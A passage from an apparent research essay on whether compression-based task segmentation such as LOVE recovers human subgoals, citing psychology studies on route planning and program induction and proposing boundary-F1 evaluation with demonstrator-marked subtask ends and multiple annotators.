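The closest evidence comes from psychology. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022) had 806 people practise finding routes through small networks of eight locations, then asked about their subgoals and compared the answers with several theories. In one of these, which they credit to Solway and colleagues (2014), the subtasks are the ones that give the shortest description of the best routes when solutions can be reused. This is close to the hypothesis behind LOVE.

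The description-length theory predicted people's answers much better than random choice did, but a theory based on the effort of planning did better still. When people named a subgoal directly, the likelihood-ratio statistic for improvement over random choice was 5,183 for the planning theory and 3,930 for the description-length theory. The description-length theory divides a network into regions, and part of the gap may come from how the researchers converted those regions into individual subgoals.

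The same experiment shows how little a recording can reveal about a subgoal. Correa and colleagues looked at cases where the person had taken one of several equally short routes. The route passed through the subgoal that the person later named 75.3 percent of the time, compared with the 70.5 percent expected from choosing at random among the shortest routes. The difference is statistically reliable, but a model with access only to the routes would have very little information about the subgoal.

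Other work is more favourable to compression. In *Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction*, Sanborn, Bourgin and colleagues (2018) asked whether people who find hierarchical solutions to a problem try to minimise the number of actions or the complexity of the solution's representation. They found evidence that people prioritise a simple representation. This makes it more plausible that people's plans are compact, but compressing their recorded actions may not recover those plans, since many plans can produce the same actions.

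Collecting better evidence would not be difficult. *MimicGen* (2023), which generates robot training data from a few human demonstrations, lets a human operator mark the end of each subtask while collecting a demonstration, although the paper used automatic detection instead. If the demonstrator made these marks, they would record the demonstrator's own boundaries. Researchers could withhold the marks during training and then compute boundary F1 against them. Pressing a button might change how people divide a task, so it would be sensible to ask some demonstrators for their plan beforehand instead.

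Several other people should annotate the same recordings. If two annotators agree at an F1 of only 0.7, a model that scores 0.7 against either of them is doing as well as a person, and a higher score against one of them might only reflect that annotator's habits.
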